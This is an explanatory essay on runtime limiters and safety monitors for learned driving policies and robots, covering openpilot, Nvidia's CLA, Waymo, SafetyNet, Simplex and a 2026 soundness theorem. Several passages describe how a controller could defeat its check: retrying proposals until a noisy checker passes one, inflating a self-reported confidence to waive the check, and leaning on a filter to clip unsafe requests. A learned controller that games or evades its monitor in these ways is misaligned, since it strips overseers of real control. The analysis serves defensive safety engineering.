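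*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* puts driver attention first among its three principles. Because a learned system monitors that attention through a camera, the claim that safety does not depend on a neural network is too strong. The post partly acknowledges this by telling users to leave the driver monitoring alone. It also allows users to replace the camera with a simpler detector that checks for hands on the wheel. That would remove the learned component, but a driver can hold the wheel and read a phone. *Safety* makes a more careful claim, calling an alert driver "necessary, but not sufficient".

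In 2026 comma.ai introduced a version of the monitoring network that was better at detecting phones, and compared 71 devices before and after the change. The time drivers spent on their phones with openpilot engaged fell significantly. This supports the use of monitoring, though the sample was small and consisted of people testing early versions of the software. It also suggests that drivers' attention depends partly on how good the network is.

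Improving the driving policy may make drivers slower to respond to its mistakes, because a policy that makes fewer mistakes gives them fewer reminders to watch the road. When Goff and colleagues gave a policy trained with a world model to 500 users for about two months, openpilot was engaged for 52% of the distance the users drove. comma.ai can replace the policy without changing the panda's code, but the 0.9 seconds may then be too short for a driver who responds more slowly. The panda cannot detect this. It also has no camera, and a limiter would need its own perception of the road to stop the car for the pedestrian.

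## Nvidia and Mercedes: a rule-based driving system alongside a learned one

A limiter needs its own view of the road to brake for a pedestrian that a learned policy has missed. Nvidia has built a driver-assistance system along these lines for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. A neural network plans the car's path, and a second program checks that path against what it detects on the road. The second program is built in the older way, with separate parts for perception, prediction and planning. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that the system would reach American roads by the end of the year. The driver still has to supervise it.

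openpilot's limiter compares numbers in messages with fixed thresholds. A limiter that checks a planned path has to decide whether the space ahead is free and will stay free. For that it needs the positions, speeds and likely movements of everyone nearby, and its permitted set changes from moment to moment. All of these inputs are estimates, so the limiter can apply a correct rule and still get the wrong answer.

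### A following-distance rule and a misread gap

One of the simplest rules of the road shows the problem. A car should keep far enough back to stop in time even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can:

gap > *v*² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

Here *v* is the car's own speed, *b* is the braking it can guarantee, *u* is the speed of the car ahead, and *B* is the hardest that car can brake. The formula subtracts the lead car's stopping distance from the follower's. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses proof-checking software to show that a car never hits the car ahead if it starts with such a gap and its controller respects a matching limit on acceleration. The proof holds for a mathematical model of two cars whose positions and speeds are known exactly.

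Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) behind one at 20 m/s. It can guarantee braking of 4 m/s², and the car ahead might brake at 8 m/s²:

30² / (2 × 4) − 20² / (2 × 8) = 112.5 − 25 = 87.5 metres

This leaves out reaction time. If the car holds its speed for half a second before braking, it needs an extra 15 metres to stop. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² during that half-second, the extra distance is about 23 metres, because it also has to lose the speed it gained.

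Even without a reaction delay, an error in measurement can defeat the rule. If the true gap is 80 metres but the sensors put it at 90, the limiter lets the car carry on, since 90 is more than 87.5. When the lead car brakes at its hardest, it comes to rest 105 metres from where the follower began braking. The follower reaches that point at

√(30² − 2 × 4 × 105) ≈ 7.7 m/s

or about 28 km/h. Harder braking might still prevent the crash, but the limiter was supposed to make that unnecessary.

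The opposite error, such as measuring a true gap of 95 metres as 85, makes the car brake unnecessarily. Engineers could catch the first error by adding a 10-metre margin to the rule, but the limiter would then also reject every gap it measures as between 87.5 and 97.5 metres, including those that really are that long and therefore safe.

A rule like this can still expose dangers that test drives miss. Prebet and colleagues tested a small neural network that chooses between braking, holding speed and accelerating, and it completed 1,000 simulations without a crash. They then used a program to search all possible situations for choices that broke the rule. It found 14,917 regions of such situations, and the researchers produced 538 crashes by sampling from them. The other cars in the simulator hardly ever braked, so the test drives had not included the event the rule guards against.

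### SafetyNet's road tests in 2021

A full driving check needs many more rules. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, describe one that engineers at Woven Planet, a Toyota company, tried on public roads. It worked in four steps:

1. A perception system listed the nearby road users, obstacles and traffic lights and placed them on a detailed map.
2. A neural network, trained on 300 hours of human driving, proposed a trajectory, meaning a series of positions and speeds for the next few seconds.
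3. A rule-based layer checked whether the car could physically follow the trajectory, whether it was legal, and whether it came too close to the predicted positions of others.
4. If the trajectory passed, the car followed it. If not, the layer generated alternatives that kept to the lane, such as holding speed or making an emergency stop. It discarded those that failed the same checks and chose the one closest to the network's plan.

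The fallback here is a driving manoeuvre, which takes far more software than cutting the fuel. Vitelli and colleagues compared the network with and without the layer in simulation:

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Network alone | Network with rule-based layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the human driver's progress | 213.9 | 277.0 |

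Collisions fell by 95%. The layer caught the network cutting corners, failing to yield, and treating a bus as car-sized. Uncomfortable braking also fell sharply, so a limiter doesn't have to make a car jerkier. However, passive driving rose by 29.5%.

But the simulations replayed only the road users that the perception system had recorded. If it had missed a pedestrian, neither the network nor the rules could react, and hitting that pedestrian would not count as a collision. The 95% therefore measures protection against bad planning but not against mistakes in perception.

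In road tests, SafetyNet drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the rule-based layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, 150 miles would produce about 0.7 collisions, so the road test was too short to confirm that rate.

A limiter can approve a plan that leaves its fallback too little room to respond, as one failure in simulation shows. A trajectory that passed every check brought the car close to the line dividing it from oncoming traffic. When an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, the fallback could not restore a comfortable distance. Vitelli and colleagues traced this partly to the lack of a rule limiting how close the car could come to the lane boundary.

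### How the CLA chooses between its two programs

Nvidia's learned driving system takes in more of the scene than SafetyNet's network, which worked from a list of objects. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described the training as running "from camera-in to actuation-out", according to Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026). In the Mercedes CLA, the network outputs a trajectory. Nvidia calls the rule-based program that runs alongside it the "classical stack"; a stack is a full set of driving software.

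The car has both systems because nobody can inspect the network part by part. In *Nvidia’s head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan* (Hawkins, 2026), Huang says of Alpamayo, Nvidia's family of driving models, that "we don't know what it can't do". Engineers can, however, test each component of the classical stack against the car industry's safety standard. The technology writer Ksenia Se, who rode in the car with Nvidia's Ali Kani, gives an example in which the network detects a gap in traffic and plans a right turn at a red light, but the classical stack blocks the turn because a sign forbids it.

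Nvidia's accounts of how the car chooses between the programs do not quite agree. In The Verge's *Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026), Xinzhou Wu, who runs Nvidia's automotive business, says that the classical stack verifies the network's trajectory at every frame and that the car's computer compares the trajectories from both programs. Huang described a "policy and safety evaluator" that returns to the simpler system when confidence is low (TechInformed, 2026). Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* lists this evaluator as a component separate from the classical stack. A diagram in an Nvidia product brief (2025) shows two possible results, a "Validated E2E Plan" (E2E means end-to-end) and a "Fallback Plan". VideoToBlog's *Navigating San Francisco*, an automated write-up of an Nvidia video and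 so a weaker source, describes a final module that chooses whichever trajectory best meets safety and comfort constraints.

These may be loose descriptions of one mechanism, but the differences matter for a limiter:

- If a broken rule triggers the switch, the network cannot widen its own permitted set.
- If low confidence triggers it, the protection depends on where the confidence figure comes from. A network can be confident and wrong, so a figure supplied by the network would let the controller influence its own check.
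- If comfort counts in the choice, safety has to rank strictly above it. Otherwise a smooth path could beat a safer one.

Nvidia's public descriptions leave out the thresholds, how often the classical stack overrules the network, and how often it does so by mistake. They also don't cover what happens when only the classical stack misreads the road.

### What the two programs share

According to VideoToBlog, the CLA has 10 cameras, 5 radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Wu calls the network "pixel-in, trajectory-out", which suggests that it relies mainly on cameras. The classical stack combines cameras with radar, according to VideoToBlog. If so, it may be able to check the network using some independent measurements, since radar can detect a car that the cameras have lost in glare. But Nvidia has not said which sensors each program uses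 in the CLA, and both probably depend heavily on the same cameras.

Much of the "classical" stack also appears to be learned. According to an Nvidia safety report, the company's perception software combines deep learning with traditional signal processing and runs more than 20 neural networks at once. The report covers Nvidia's driving software in general and does not mention the CLA. In June 2026 Nvidia described its safety guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions", but included "world model perception" among them. A trained network can be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, without following rules an engineer wrote.

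"Classical" therefore seems to describe how the program is divided. The rule against turning on red is fixed and readable, but it may rely on a neural network to detect the sign. If the network misses the sign, the program won't apply the rule. Only the fixed rules are strictly a limiter in the sense used for the throttle, and they depend on a learned component for their measurements.

The two programs also share hardware. VideoToBlog describes a single computing module in the car. By Koopman's standard, this would put the controller and its check in one fault containment region unless something separates them. Nvidia's newer operating system for robotaxis uses a software layer to isolate safety-critical functions from faults elsewhere. Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* promises "independent safety checks" for the learned model but doesn't explain what makes them independent.

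For now, the supervising driver covers some of these gaps. The CLA's system is at Level 2 on the industry's automation scale, so if it detects a failure, it can return control to the driver. At Level 4, the car drives itself within set conditions and has to reach a safe state without help. Nvidia plans to use two computers, more sensors and lidar for Level 4.

### Waymo's check on learned trajectories

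Waymo, which already runs driverless taxis, also checks the output of a learned driving model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a large model that combines camera, lidar and radar data. A smaller version, trained to reproduce its behaviour, runs in the car and generates trajectories. A "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" then verifies them.

The model passes some information between its parts as lists of numbers that engineers can't interpret directly. It also produces explicit objects, such as vehicles and lanes, which are needed to apply a rule about distance. Waymo gives these objects as one reason that safety validation is possible.

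But the same model also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on them, a pedestrian the model missed could be absent from both the plan and the check. Similarly, if the model read an 80-metre gap as 90 metres, the check could use the same wrong distance. Waymo's lidar makes such errors less likely because it measures distance directly, day or night. Waymo doesn't explain whether the validation layer has any perception of its own, which traffic rules it enforces or how often it rejects a plan.

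### How much a second program helps

A second program can catch the first one's errors only if it does not make the same ones. Suppose a network plans a dangerous path once in 1,000 hours of driving, and the second program misses 1% of dangerous paths regardless of their cause. A dangerous path then gets through once in 100,000 hours. But the network's mistakes may cluster in scenes that are hard for any camera, such as a person in dark clothes at night. If the second program therefore misses half of the dangerous paths, one gets through every 2,000 hours. Different sensors help more in these scenes than a second program that uses the same images.

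The check also has many chances to be wrong. If it examines 20 plans a second and wrongly rejects one in a million, it makes a mistake about every 14 hours:

1,000,000 / (20 × 3,600) ≈ 14 hours

If the car braked suddenly on a clear road that often, its driver and the driver behind would notice. Engineers can require several rejections in a row before the car reacts, much as the German torque monitor waits half a second, but at 30 m/s the car travels 15 metres in that time.

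Speed is another weakness of the older design. Wu says a classical stack usually takes several hundred milliseconds to turn sensor data into a plan, while Nvidia's network takes less than 100. At 30 m/s, a car covers 9 metres in 300 milliseconds and 3 metres in 100. A check that waits for the slower program may therefore test a new plan against outdated information about the road.

Companies that build around a single learned system also argue that it scales better. The British company Wayve sells driving software to many carmakers, and its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that building a separate network for each application would overload the company. He wants to spread the cost over "one large intelligence" that adapts quickly to each customer's needs. A podcast from the chip designer Arm presents Wayve's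 approach as a simpler alternative to brittle rule-based systems and describes a drive from London to Cambridge using perception alone, with no prior map data.

The best technical argument on this side is that a list of objects leaves out information the car needs. Many rule-based programs classify a police officer waving traffic through a red light as a pedestrian near a red light. A network that has learned from human drivers may correctly follow the officer's signal, but a rule may then stop the car in the junction. Engineers can add exceptions for police officers, roadworkers and broken lights, but each one lengthens the check, as new engine functions do for the German torque monitor.

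Kendall's argument about cost and the drive to Cambridge make a good case for letting a network drive, but a weaker one against checking it. Neither shows how often a network plans something that a simple distance rule would have stopped. SafetyNet's simulations suggest that such errors can be common in a weak network, but they don't show how many remain in one trained on far more driving.

### What happened on the road in 2025 and 2026

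Se noticed a little "ghost" braking and hesitation in the CLA, but the ride doesn't show whether the rule-based or the learned program was responsible. According to Hawkins, an Nvidia executive claimed that in the company's own comparison, drivers had to take over about as often with its system as with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which Hawkins describes as relying exclusively on end-to-end networks. If so, the rule-based system has not made the car noticeably easier to supervise. It could still prevent crashes without reducing the number of takeovers, since needless braking adds takeovers and preventing a collision may not change the count.

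Hawkins reports that Tesla's system has covered more than 8.5 billion miles and links it to 23 injuries and at least two deaths. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the system had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. A fixed rule could in principle block both errors if it received correct information about the light and the lane.

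Waymo reports more than 100 million miles without a driver and less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. This is strong evidence for Waymo's system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes, because Waymo also uses lidar and detailed maps and chooses where its cars operate. Tesla's system works on a much wider range of roads, with a human who may or may not prevent a crash, so comparing the two records can't show whether a second program helps.

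A validation layer hasn't kept Waymo from breaking traffic rules either. In the same month, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and the company recalled its software that December. Hawkins also mentions Waymo cars that blocked junctions in San Francisco during a power cut. A check for collisions alone would not have flagged those cars, because a stationary car is unlikely to hit anything.

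### Whether the car can still complete its journey

Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested this limitation in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. In their simulator, a car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal within a fuel budget. They gave the car faulty high-level commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint, and ran each type of monitor 108 times.

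The monitors that checked only for collisions and similar dangers detected none of the commands that made the journey impossible. One of them followed Simplex, a design in which a trusted controller takes over when an untrusted one threatens safety. With this monitor, the car completed 44% of its journeys, the same share as with no monitor. Another monitor stepped in about 50 times per run, and the car completed only 40%.

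Tsai and Hariri's own monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects any command that would make the car unsafe or the rest of the journey impossible. With this monitor, the car completed 73% of its journeys, and its rate of entering restricted areas fell from 31% to 15%.

The collision monitors detected none of the journey problems because they had no information about checkpoints or fuel. A simpler journey monitor checked the same journey rules, but only for the car's current state. It detected problems in 41% of runs, but the car completed only 44% of its journeys because the monitor often reacted when recovery was already difficult. A limiter for a whole journey therefore has to predict as well as measure, and its predictions add another source of error.

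A rule-based planner issued most of the commands in these tests, and a smaller trial used a learned policy. Tsai and Hariri also gave the monitor the full purpose of the journey as checkpoints, forbidden areas and a budget, which a passenger's spoken request would rarely include.

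## When a limiter's guarantee holds for any controller: Simplex and a 2026 theorem

The monitors that Tsai and Hariri compared are examples of runtime assurance, which checks an untrusted controller while it runs and switches to a trusted fallback when the controller threatens a safety condition. The approach suits machine learning because engineers could retrain or replace the controller without repeating the safety argument. comma.ai already does this when it changes openpilot's driving policy without changing the panda's rules. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) proved what is required for such a guarantee to hold with any controller, even one that knows the limiter and tries to defeat it.

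### Two controllers and a switch

Simplex is the best-known design in runtime assurance. Lui Sha and other engineers proposed it in the 1990s for trying out new controllers on dangerous machines and updating control software while it was running. It has three parts. A high-performance controller runs the machine most of the time, although nobody has shown that it is safe. A safe controller is simple enough to analyse but does the job less well, and may be able only to stop the machine. A monitor decides which controller is connected to the actuators.

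The monitor's rule depends on which states the safe controller can recover from. A simple program can bring a balanced broom upright from a tilt of 5 degrees, but probably not from 40. The states from which the safe controller can recover are called its region of attraction. The untrusted controller can take any action while the machine is inside that region, but the monitor has to switch to the safe controller before the machine leaves it.

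In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built this design around neural networks for two machines. One was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that pivots on the end of a motor-driven arm and falls over unless the motor keeps correcting it. They trained a 769-parameter network in simulation to hold the rod upright. The safe controller multiplies four measurements (two angles and their rates of change) by fixed constants and adds the results.

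Nesti and colleagues approximated the region of attraction with an ellipsoid, so the monitor only has to calculate one number:

instability index = *x*ᵀ*Px*

Here *x* is the list of four measurements and *P* is a table of constants, chosen to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds. It switches to the safe controller when the index reaches 1, and back to the network when the index falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching. In one test, someone pushed the pendulum and the network made the swing worse. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which steadied the pendulum, and then switched back to the network.

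The other machine was a small rover driving along a corridor. Its monitor used only distances measured by lidar. As an obstacle got closer, the monitor limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. They also simulated a cyber-attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover weaved, but the monitor slowed it where the walls were close, and the rover reached the end without a collision.

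The network and the monitor shared one chip. A hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated parts, gave each its own memory and processor cores. Only the trusted part could reach the motors, and it read the lidar directly. This separation is better than what Barr described in the Camry, though a fault in the chip could still stop everything.

Even so, parts of the safety argument relied on the particular network. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side margins small because the corridor was only about two metres wide. They reasoned that this was safe because the network could not command more than 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. For the pendulum, a strict monitor would predict where the next command would take the rod, since one bad command could carry it beyond recovery before the next check. The researchers left out this prediction to save computing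 time. They noted that the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region and that the problem never occurred in their experiments, but it might occur with a different network.

### Adjusting an output instead of switching

A safety filter changes the controller's output as little as it can. If a network commands an acceleration of 2.0 m/s² and the safe maximum is 1.4, the filter sends 1.4 and leaves the network in control. A Simplex monitor would instead switch to the safe controller until the machine had recovered. The rover combined the two approaches, since its speed limits worked like a filter and its final stop like a Simplex monitor.

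Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) compare the drawbacks of filtering and switching in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. A filter usually has to solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle, and for some machines nobody can guarantee that it will finish in time. Near the edge of the safe region, it may also turn on and off rapidly (chattering), which wears out actuators. Switching takes less computing, but it gives up everything the better controller can do, and a monitor that underestimates the region of attraction will switch too early.

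Jäger and colleagues chose Simplex for a wheeled robot that has to stay within 1 metre of a path, as a parcel robot on a pavement would. They tested how far ahead the monitor must predict. In simulations that used the same equations as the safety proof, predicting one 50-millisecond control cycle ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres in 4,000 runs with injected steering faults. The real robot's wheels slip and its motors respond late, and with the same setting it strayed 5 to 11 metres, depending on the test. Only predicting 0.75 seconds ahead kept it within the limit in every configuration.

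With the prediction set to 0.6 seconds, a neural network trained to imitate a human operator then drove the robot along an urban route. The robot strayed at most 0.41 metres over three runs, with about one brief intervention in each. The proof was correct for its equations, but on the real robot the guarantee held only with a margin the researchers had found by experiment.

### Ten tries at a 5% test

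Classical Simplex assumes that the untrusted controller produces one output at a time. Many newer controllers generate several proposals and offer another if a check rejects one. Wan and colleagues show that these retries can cause a check that looks reliable to fail.

Suppose a robot arm can reach across a bench by any of several paths, and a person is standing where every path is dangerous. A checker tests each path with a separate noisy measurement and wrongly passes a dangerous one 5% of the time. The robot takes the first path that passes. If the measurement errors are independent, the probability that it moves along a dangerous path after at most *k* tries is

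1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

which is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50. At ten tries a second, 50 tries take five seconds.

The result depends on how the errors are related:

| Number of tries | Independent errors | Errors that never coincide (the worst case) | Errors that always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.05 |

Wan and colleagues call this selection inflation. A controller can cause it without trying to deceive anyone, by proposing different paths until one passes. Statisticians see the same effect when researchers run many tests and report only the one that passes. The checker's 5% applies to a single path chosen in advance, but the robot's path was selected because it passed.

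### Certifying the whole permitted set

The fix is to work out the permitted set before considering any proposal, and to limit the probability that the set contains even one bad action. Wan and colleagues call this property setwise soundness. If the set contains no bad action, the limiter will not wrongly pass one, however many proposals the controller makes.

Engineers first write a contract, a rule that defines which states of the machine count as violations, such as a collision. An action is "bad" in a given state if it would break the contract or take the machine to a state from which the fallback could no longer prevent a violation. For example, driving towards a wall becomes bad once going any further would leave too little room to stop.

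The theorem also assumes that the controller can't bypass the limiter. The machine carries out the proposed action if it is in the permitted set, and otherwise the fallback takes over. The controller has no other route to the actuators and can't enlarge the set. It may shrink the set, for instance by suggesting a few actions from which the limiter removes any it can't certify. But if the limiter waives its check whenever the controller reports high confidence, a controller can bypass the limiter by always reporting high confidence. Nvidia's evaluator would have this weakness if its confidence figure came from the network.

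Wan and colleagues prove the result for one limiter on one route to the actuators. A car with separate limiters for steering and braking would need a new calculation, because a command that one limiter permits may be safe only if the other limiter acts in a certain way.

The remaining assumption is that the fallback will keep the contract from any state that permitted actions can lead to, which engineers must show before the machine runs. The fallback doesn't have to be a good controller in general. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, simulated a tenth-scale racing car among obstacles, with a conventional steering program and a simple backup. The steering program alone crashed in all five runs and the backup alone in four. With a filter that used the backup when needed, the car finished all five runs without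 a crash, although the filter overrode the steering program 58% of the time on average.

The filter used a neural network to represent the states from which the backup could recover, and another program had verified that network over its whole range. A limiter can therefore contain a trained part if someone proves that the part has the necessary property. But the proof assumes that Clement and colleagues' model of how the car behaves under the backup matches the car exactly, and the slipping wheels of Jäger's robot show how much a mismatch can matter.

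### The bound and its proof

A limiter rarely knows the state of the world exactly. Wan and colleagues therefore have it calculate a range of states that its measurements can't rule out, and permit only actions that are acceptable in all of them. If the gap to the car ahead might be anything from 80 to 100 metres, the limiter plans for 80. Over a run of *T* decisions, the guarantee is

probability of breaking the contract ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η

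- Γ (capital gamma) is the probability that the true state falls outside the calculated range at any point in the run.
- ε_t (epsilon) is the probability that the limiter makes an error of calculation at decision *t* and permits an action that is not acceptable throughout the range.
- η (eta) is the risk left over from the design stage, for example that the fallback does not work as the engineers had shown.

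Nothing on the right-hand side involves the controller, so the bound stays the same if someone retrains the controller or replaces it mid-run.

The middle term can become large. A limiter that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. If each has a one in 100,000 chance of a calculation error, the middle term reaches 0.36, which is far too high. A limiter that applies a fixed rule, with no random sampling, can make every ε zero. If Γ and η are 0.001 each, this lowers the bound from 0.362 to 0.002. Wan and colleagues conclude that the only statistical part of a limiter should be its estimate of the state.

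Γ is also easy to underestimate. If an engineer gives each of 13 measurements its own 95% range and the errors are independent, all 13 ranges contain the true values only 51% of the time. The engineer may still think the whole estimate is 95% reliable.

The proof has two steps. First, because there is no bypass, the machine carries out a proposal only if it is in the permitted set, so it can carry out a bad proposal only when the set contains a bad action. Second, whenever the set contains a bad action, a controller that could see the true state and the set could choose it. The highest probability with which any controller can get a bad action carried out therefore equals the probability that the set contains one.

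The other step covers a whole run. Suppose that no permitted set contains a bad action and that the engineers' claims about the fallback are true. Then at each decision the machine either carries out an acceptable action or enters the fallback from a state the fallback can handle, so it keeps the contract. A violation can happen only if some permitted set contains a bad action or a claim about the fallback is false, so its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of these failures.

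The first step gives a necessary and sufficient condition. Without setwise soundness, no limiter can bound the probability that *some* controller will get a bad action through. The second step gives only a sufficient condition for keeping the contract. Setwise soundness is not necessary for safety, because a machine may carry out an action that nobody could certify without harm resulting. An engineer who knows a lot about one controller may be able to show that it is safe by other means, but would have to do so again after each retraining.

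Simplex is a special case with one proposal at a time, a perfectly known state and a fixed switching rule. In this case, Γ and every ε are zero, so only η remains.

### When the limiter cannot tell two situations apart

The bound helps only if a limiter can find a permitted set that is sound and large enough to be useful. Wan and colleagues' other theorem shows when this is impossible.

Suppose a car's sensors detect a dark shape on the road. It is either a shadow or a person lying down. Holding speed is acceptable in the first situation and bad in the second. Three numbers describe the limiter's position:

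- α (alpha) is the probability that the permitted set contains a bad action when the shape is a person.
- β (beta) is the probability that the limiter refuses to let the car hold its speed when the shape is a shadow.
- δ (delta) measures how different the two situations look to the limiter. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if the limiter could always tell them apart.

Whatever rule the limiter uses,

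α + β + δ ≥ 1

Suppose engineers require α to be 0.01, and the two situations look so similar that δ is 0.1. Then β is at least 1 − 0.01 − 0.1 = 0.89, so the limiter has to intervene at least 89% of the time when there is only a shadow.

If the shape is a person, the limiter may permit holding speed at most 1% of the time. Its decision depends only on what it observes, so by the definition of δ, the probability of any decision can differ by at most 10 percentage points between a person and a shadow. The limiter can therefore permit holding speed at most 11% of the time if the shape is a shadow. Raising this maximum requires a better sensor, not a better algorithm. If a thermal camera raised δ to 0.9, the maximum would be 91%.

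Engineers may also be able to avoid the dilemma by showing at the design stage that one of the situations can't arise, for instance on a fenced track. Otherwise, the limiter may find an action that is acceptable in both, such as slowing down gently while the shape is still far away. If there is no such action, it has to use the fallback. Keeping α low may therefore mean stopping unnecessarily for a shadow, and no tuning of the rule can prevent that.

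### Both theorems applied to the throttle monitor

The German torque monitor already certifies a whole set of torques, because level 2 allows any torque up to the limit it looks up, say 70 Nm. If level 1 requested 120 Nm a hundred times, it would meet the same limit each time, because a repeated request doesn't trigger a new random test. The lookup is deterministic, so every ε is zero if the table is right. Γ covers pedal and speed readings whose errors exceed the margin, and η covers a failed shut-off circuit.

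Because level 2 has a half-second delay, the contract guarantees only that a steady excess over 70 Nm of engine torque will not last much longer than half a second.

The no-bypass assumption holds while the driver sets the limit with the pedal, but it fails when level 2 raises the limit to match a learned policy's request. The policy then enlarges its own set of permitted actions, as it would if reporting high confidence raised the limit.

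The observation theorem applies to the double fault that NASA described, in which stray electrical paths in the pedal make both sensors report a press that never happened. If the voltages are the same as for a real press, δ is 0. A monitor that reads only the pedal and allows full power on 99% of real presses has a β of 0.01, so its α is at least 0.99, meaning that it also allows full power on at least 99% of false presses. Brake override helps because it adds a signal that is likely to differ between real and false presses, since a driver whose car is running away will probably brake. In the theorem's terms, NASA's case that such faults are unlikely is a design-stage argument, and any error in it is part of η.

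### What the guarantee leaves open for an opaque objective

Within the contract, the bound holds whatever the controller's aim. It covers a network that acts only to keep the ride smooth, one that acts to arrive early, and one that searches for gaps in the limiter, so engineers don't have to find out which of these they have trained.

The theorem protects only against behavior that breaks the contract. If the contract is about steady excess torque, a network can cause hesitation at a junction, or surges shorter than the monitor's delay, without breaking it.

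Another gap concerns the fallback. Wan and colleagues count a rejected proposal as a loss of performance, because the fallback still satisfies the contract. A controller whose proposals were rejected every few minutes would make the car useless but still satisfy the bound. It could also be dangerous if each rejection handed the steering to a driver who was not ready. The bound would not account for this danger unless the engineers had included unprepared drivers in their proof about the fallback.

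The main difficulty is therefore writing the contract rather than understanding the controller. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for machines that use large general-purpose AI models, and argue against letting those models control the machine directly. They also list writing specifications as an unsolved problem. A contract about distance or torque can be written as a simple formula, but nobody has a comparable formula for driving considerately.

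### Training a policy with the limiter in place

Engineers can also run the limiter while a policy is still learning by trial and error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several ways to do this. The limiter can block forbidden actions before the policy chooses, which works well when there are only a few options. It can reject the chosen action, which is then usually replaced by a fallback's action. Or it can project the action, replacing it with the nearest permitted one.

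Blocking unsafe actions can make learning both safer and faster. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents crossed a simulated grid where they could slip into lava. Agents with a limiter earned high rewards early and broke the safety rule only a few times. An agent without one eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking the rule throughout training.

Replacing a policy's actions hurts performance more if the filter is added only after training. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a substituted action may be safe but perform poorly. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that running the filter during training reduced chattering and improved the final performance of the policy and filter together, because the policy could learn to account for the filter.

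*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a limiter need not reduce final performance. The proof requires a filter that stops every unsafe action, leaves every safe one unchanged, and stays the same after training. A policy that learns to do its best with such a filter performs as well as the best possible safe policy. In tests on a standard set of simulated tasks, policies trained with a filter had no violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of policies trained without one. Real filters will seldom be this exact, since a filter that allows for slipping wheels also has to forbid some safe actions.

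The proof covers the policy and filter together. The policy may be unsafe without the filter, and training may not make it safer. If a filter turns requests for 150, 200 and 300 Nm into 70 Nm, all three earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn from the reward which is closest to acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. A policy could end up requesting 300 Nm every time and depend on the filter to reduce it.

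The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the size of each correction. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which policies trained this way often did better than policies trained with a constant penalty or none. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a projecting limiter alone slowed learning, but that adding a similar term brought performance up to that of training without a limiter.

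Other methods add no safety term to the reward. The policy in *FAITH* (2026) still adapts to the filter, because an intervention changes what happens next and so changes the reward the policy earns. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes policies that learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid needless overrides. But both filters are learned, so Wan's guarantee would apply only if someone proved that their permitted sets were sound, as Clement and colleagues did for their own.

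In *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages* (2019), Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues measured both performance and reliance on the limiter. They trained networks to control the accelerator and brake of a simulated car following another on a motorway. The networks imitated two hours of driving by the simulator's own driver program, which kept a two-second gap and never encountered an emergency stop. The limiter calculated the gap in seconds and the time to a collision at the current speeds. When either was too short, it set a minimum braking force, and the car applied the greater of the network's braking force and this minimum.

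In the tests, the road was sometimes slippery and the car ahead braked hard about once an hour. The researchers deliberately made one network too small, so that the limiter would have something to do. Each version drove for 10 hours:

| Version | Crashes | Actions the limiter changed | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, no limiter | 6 | – | 0 m |
| Small network with limiter | 0 | 360 | 7.3 m |
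| Small network with limiter, retrained | 0 | 198 | 13.1 m |
| Larger network with limiter | 0 | 0 | 23.8 m |

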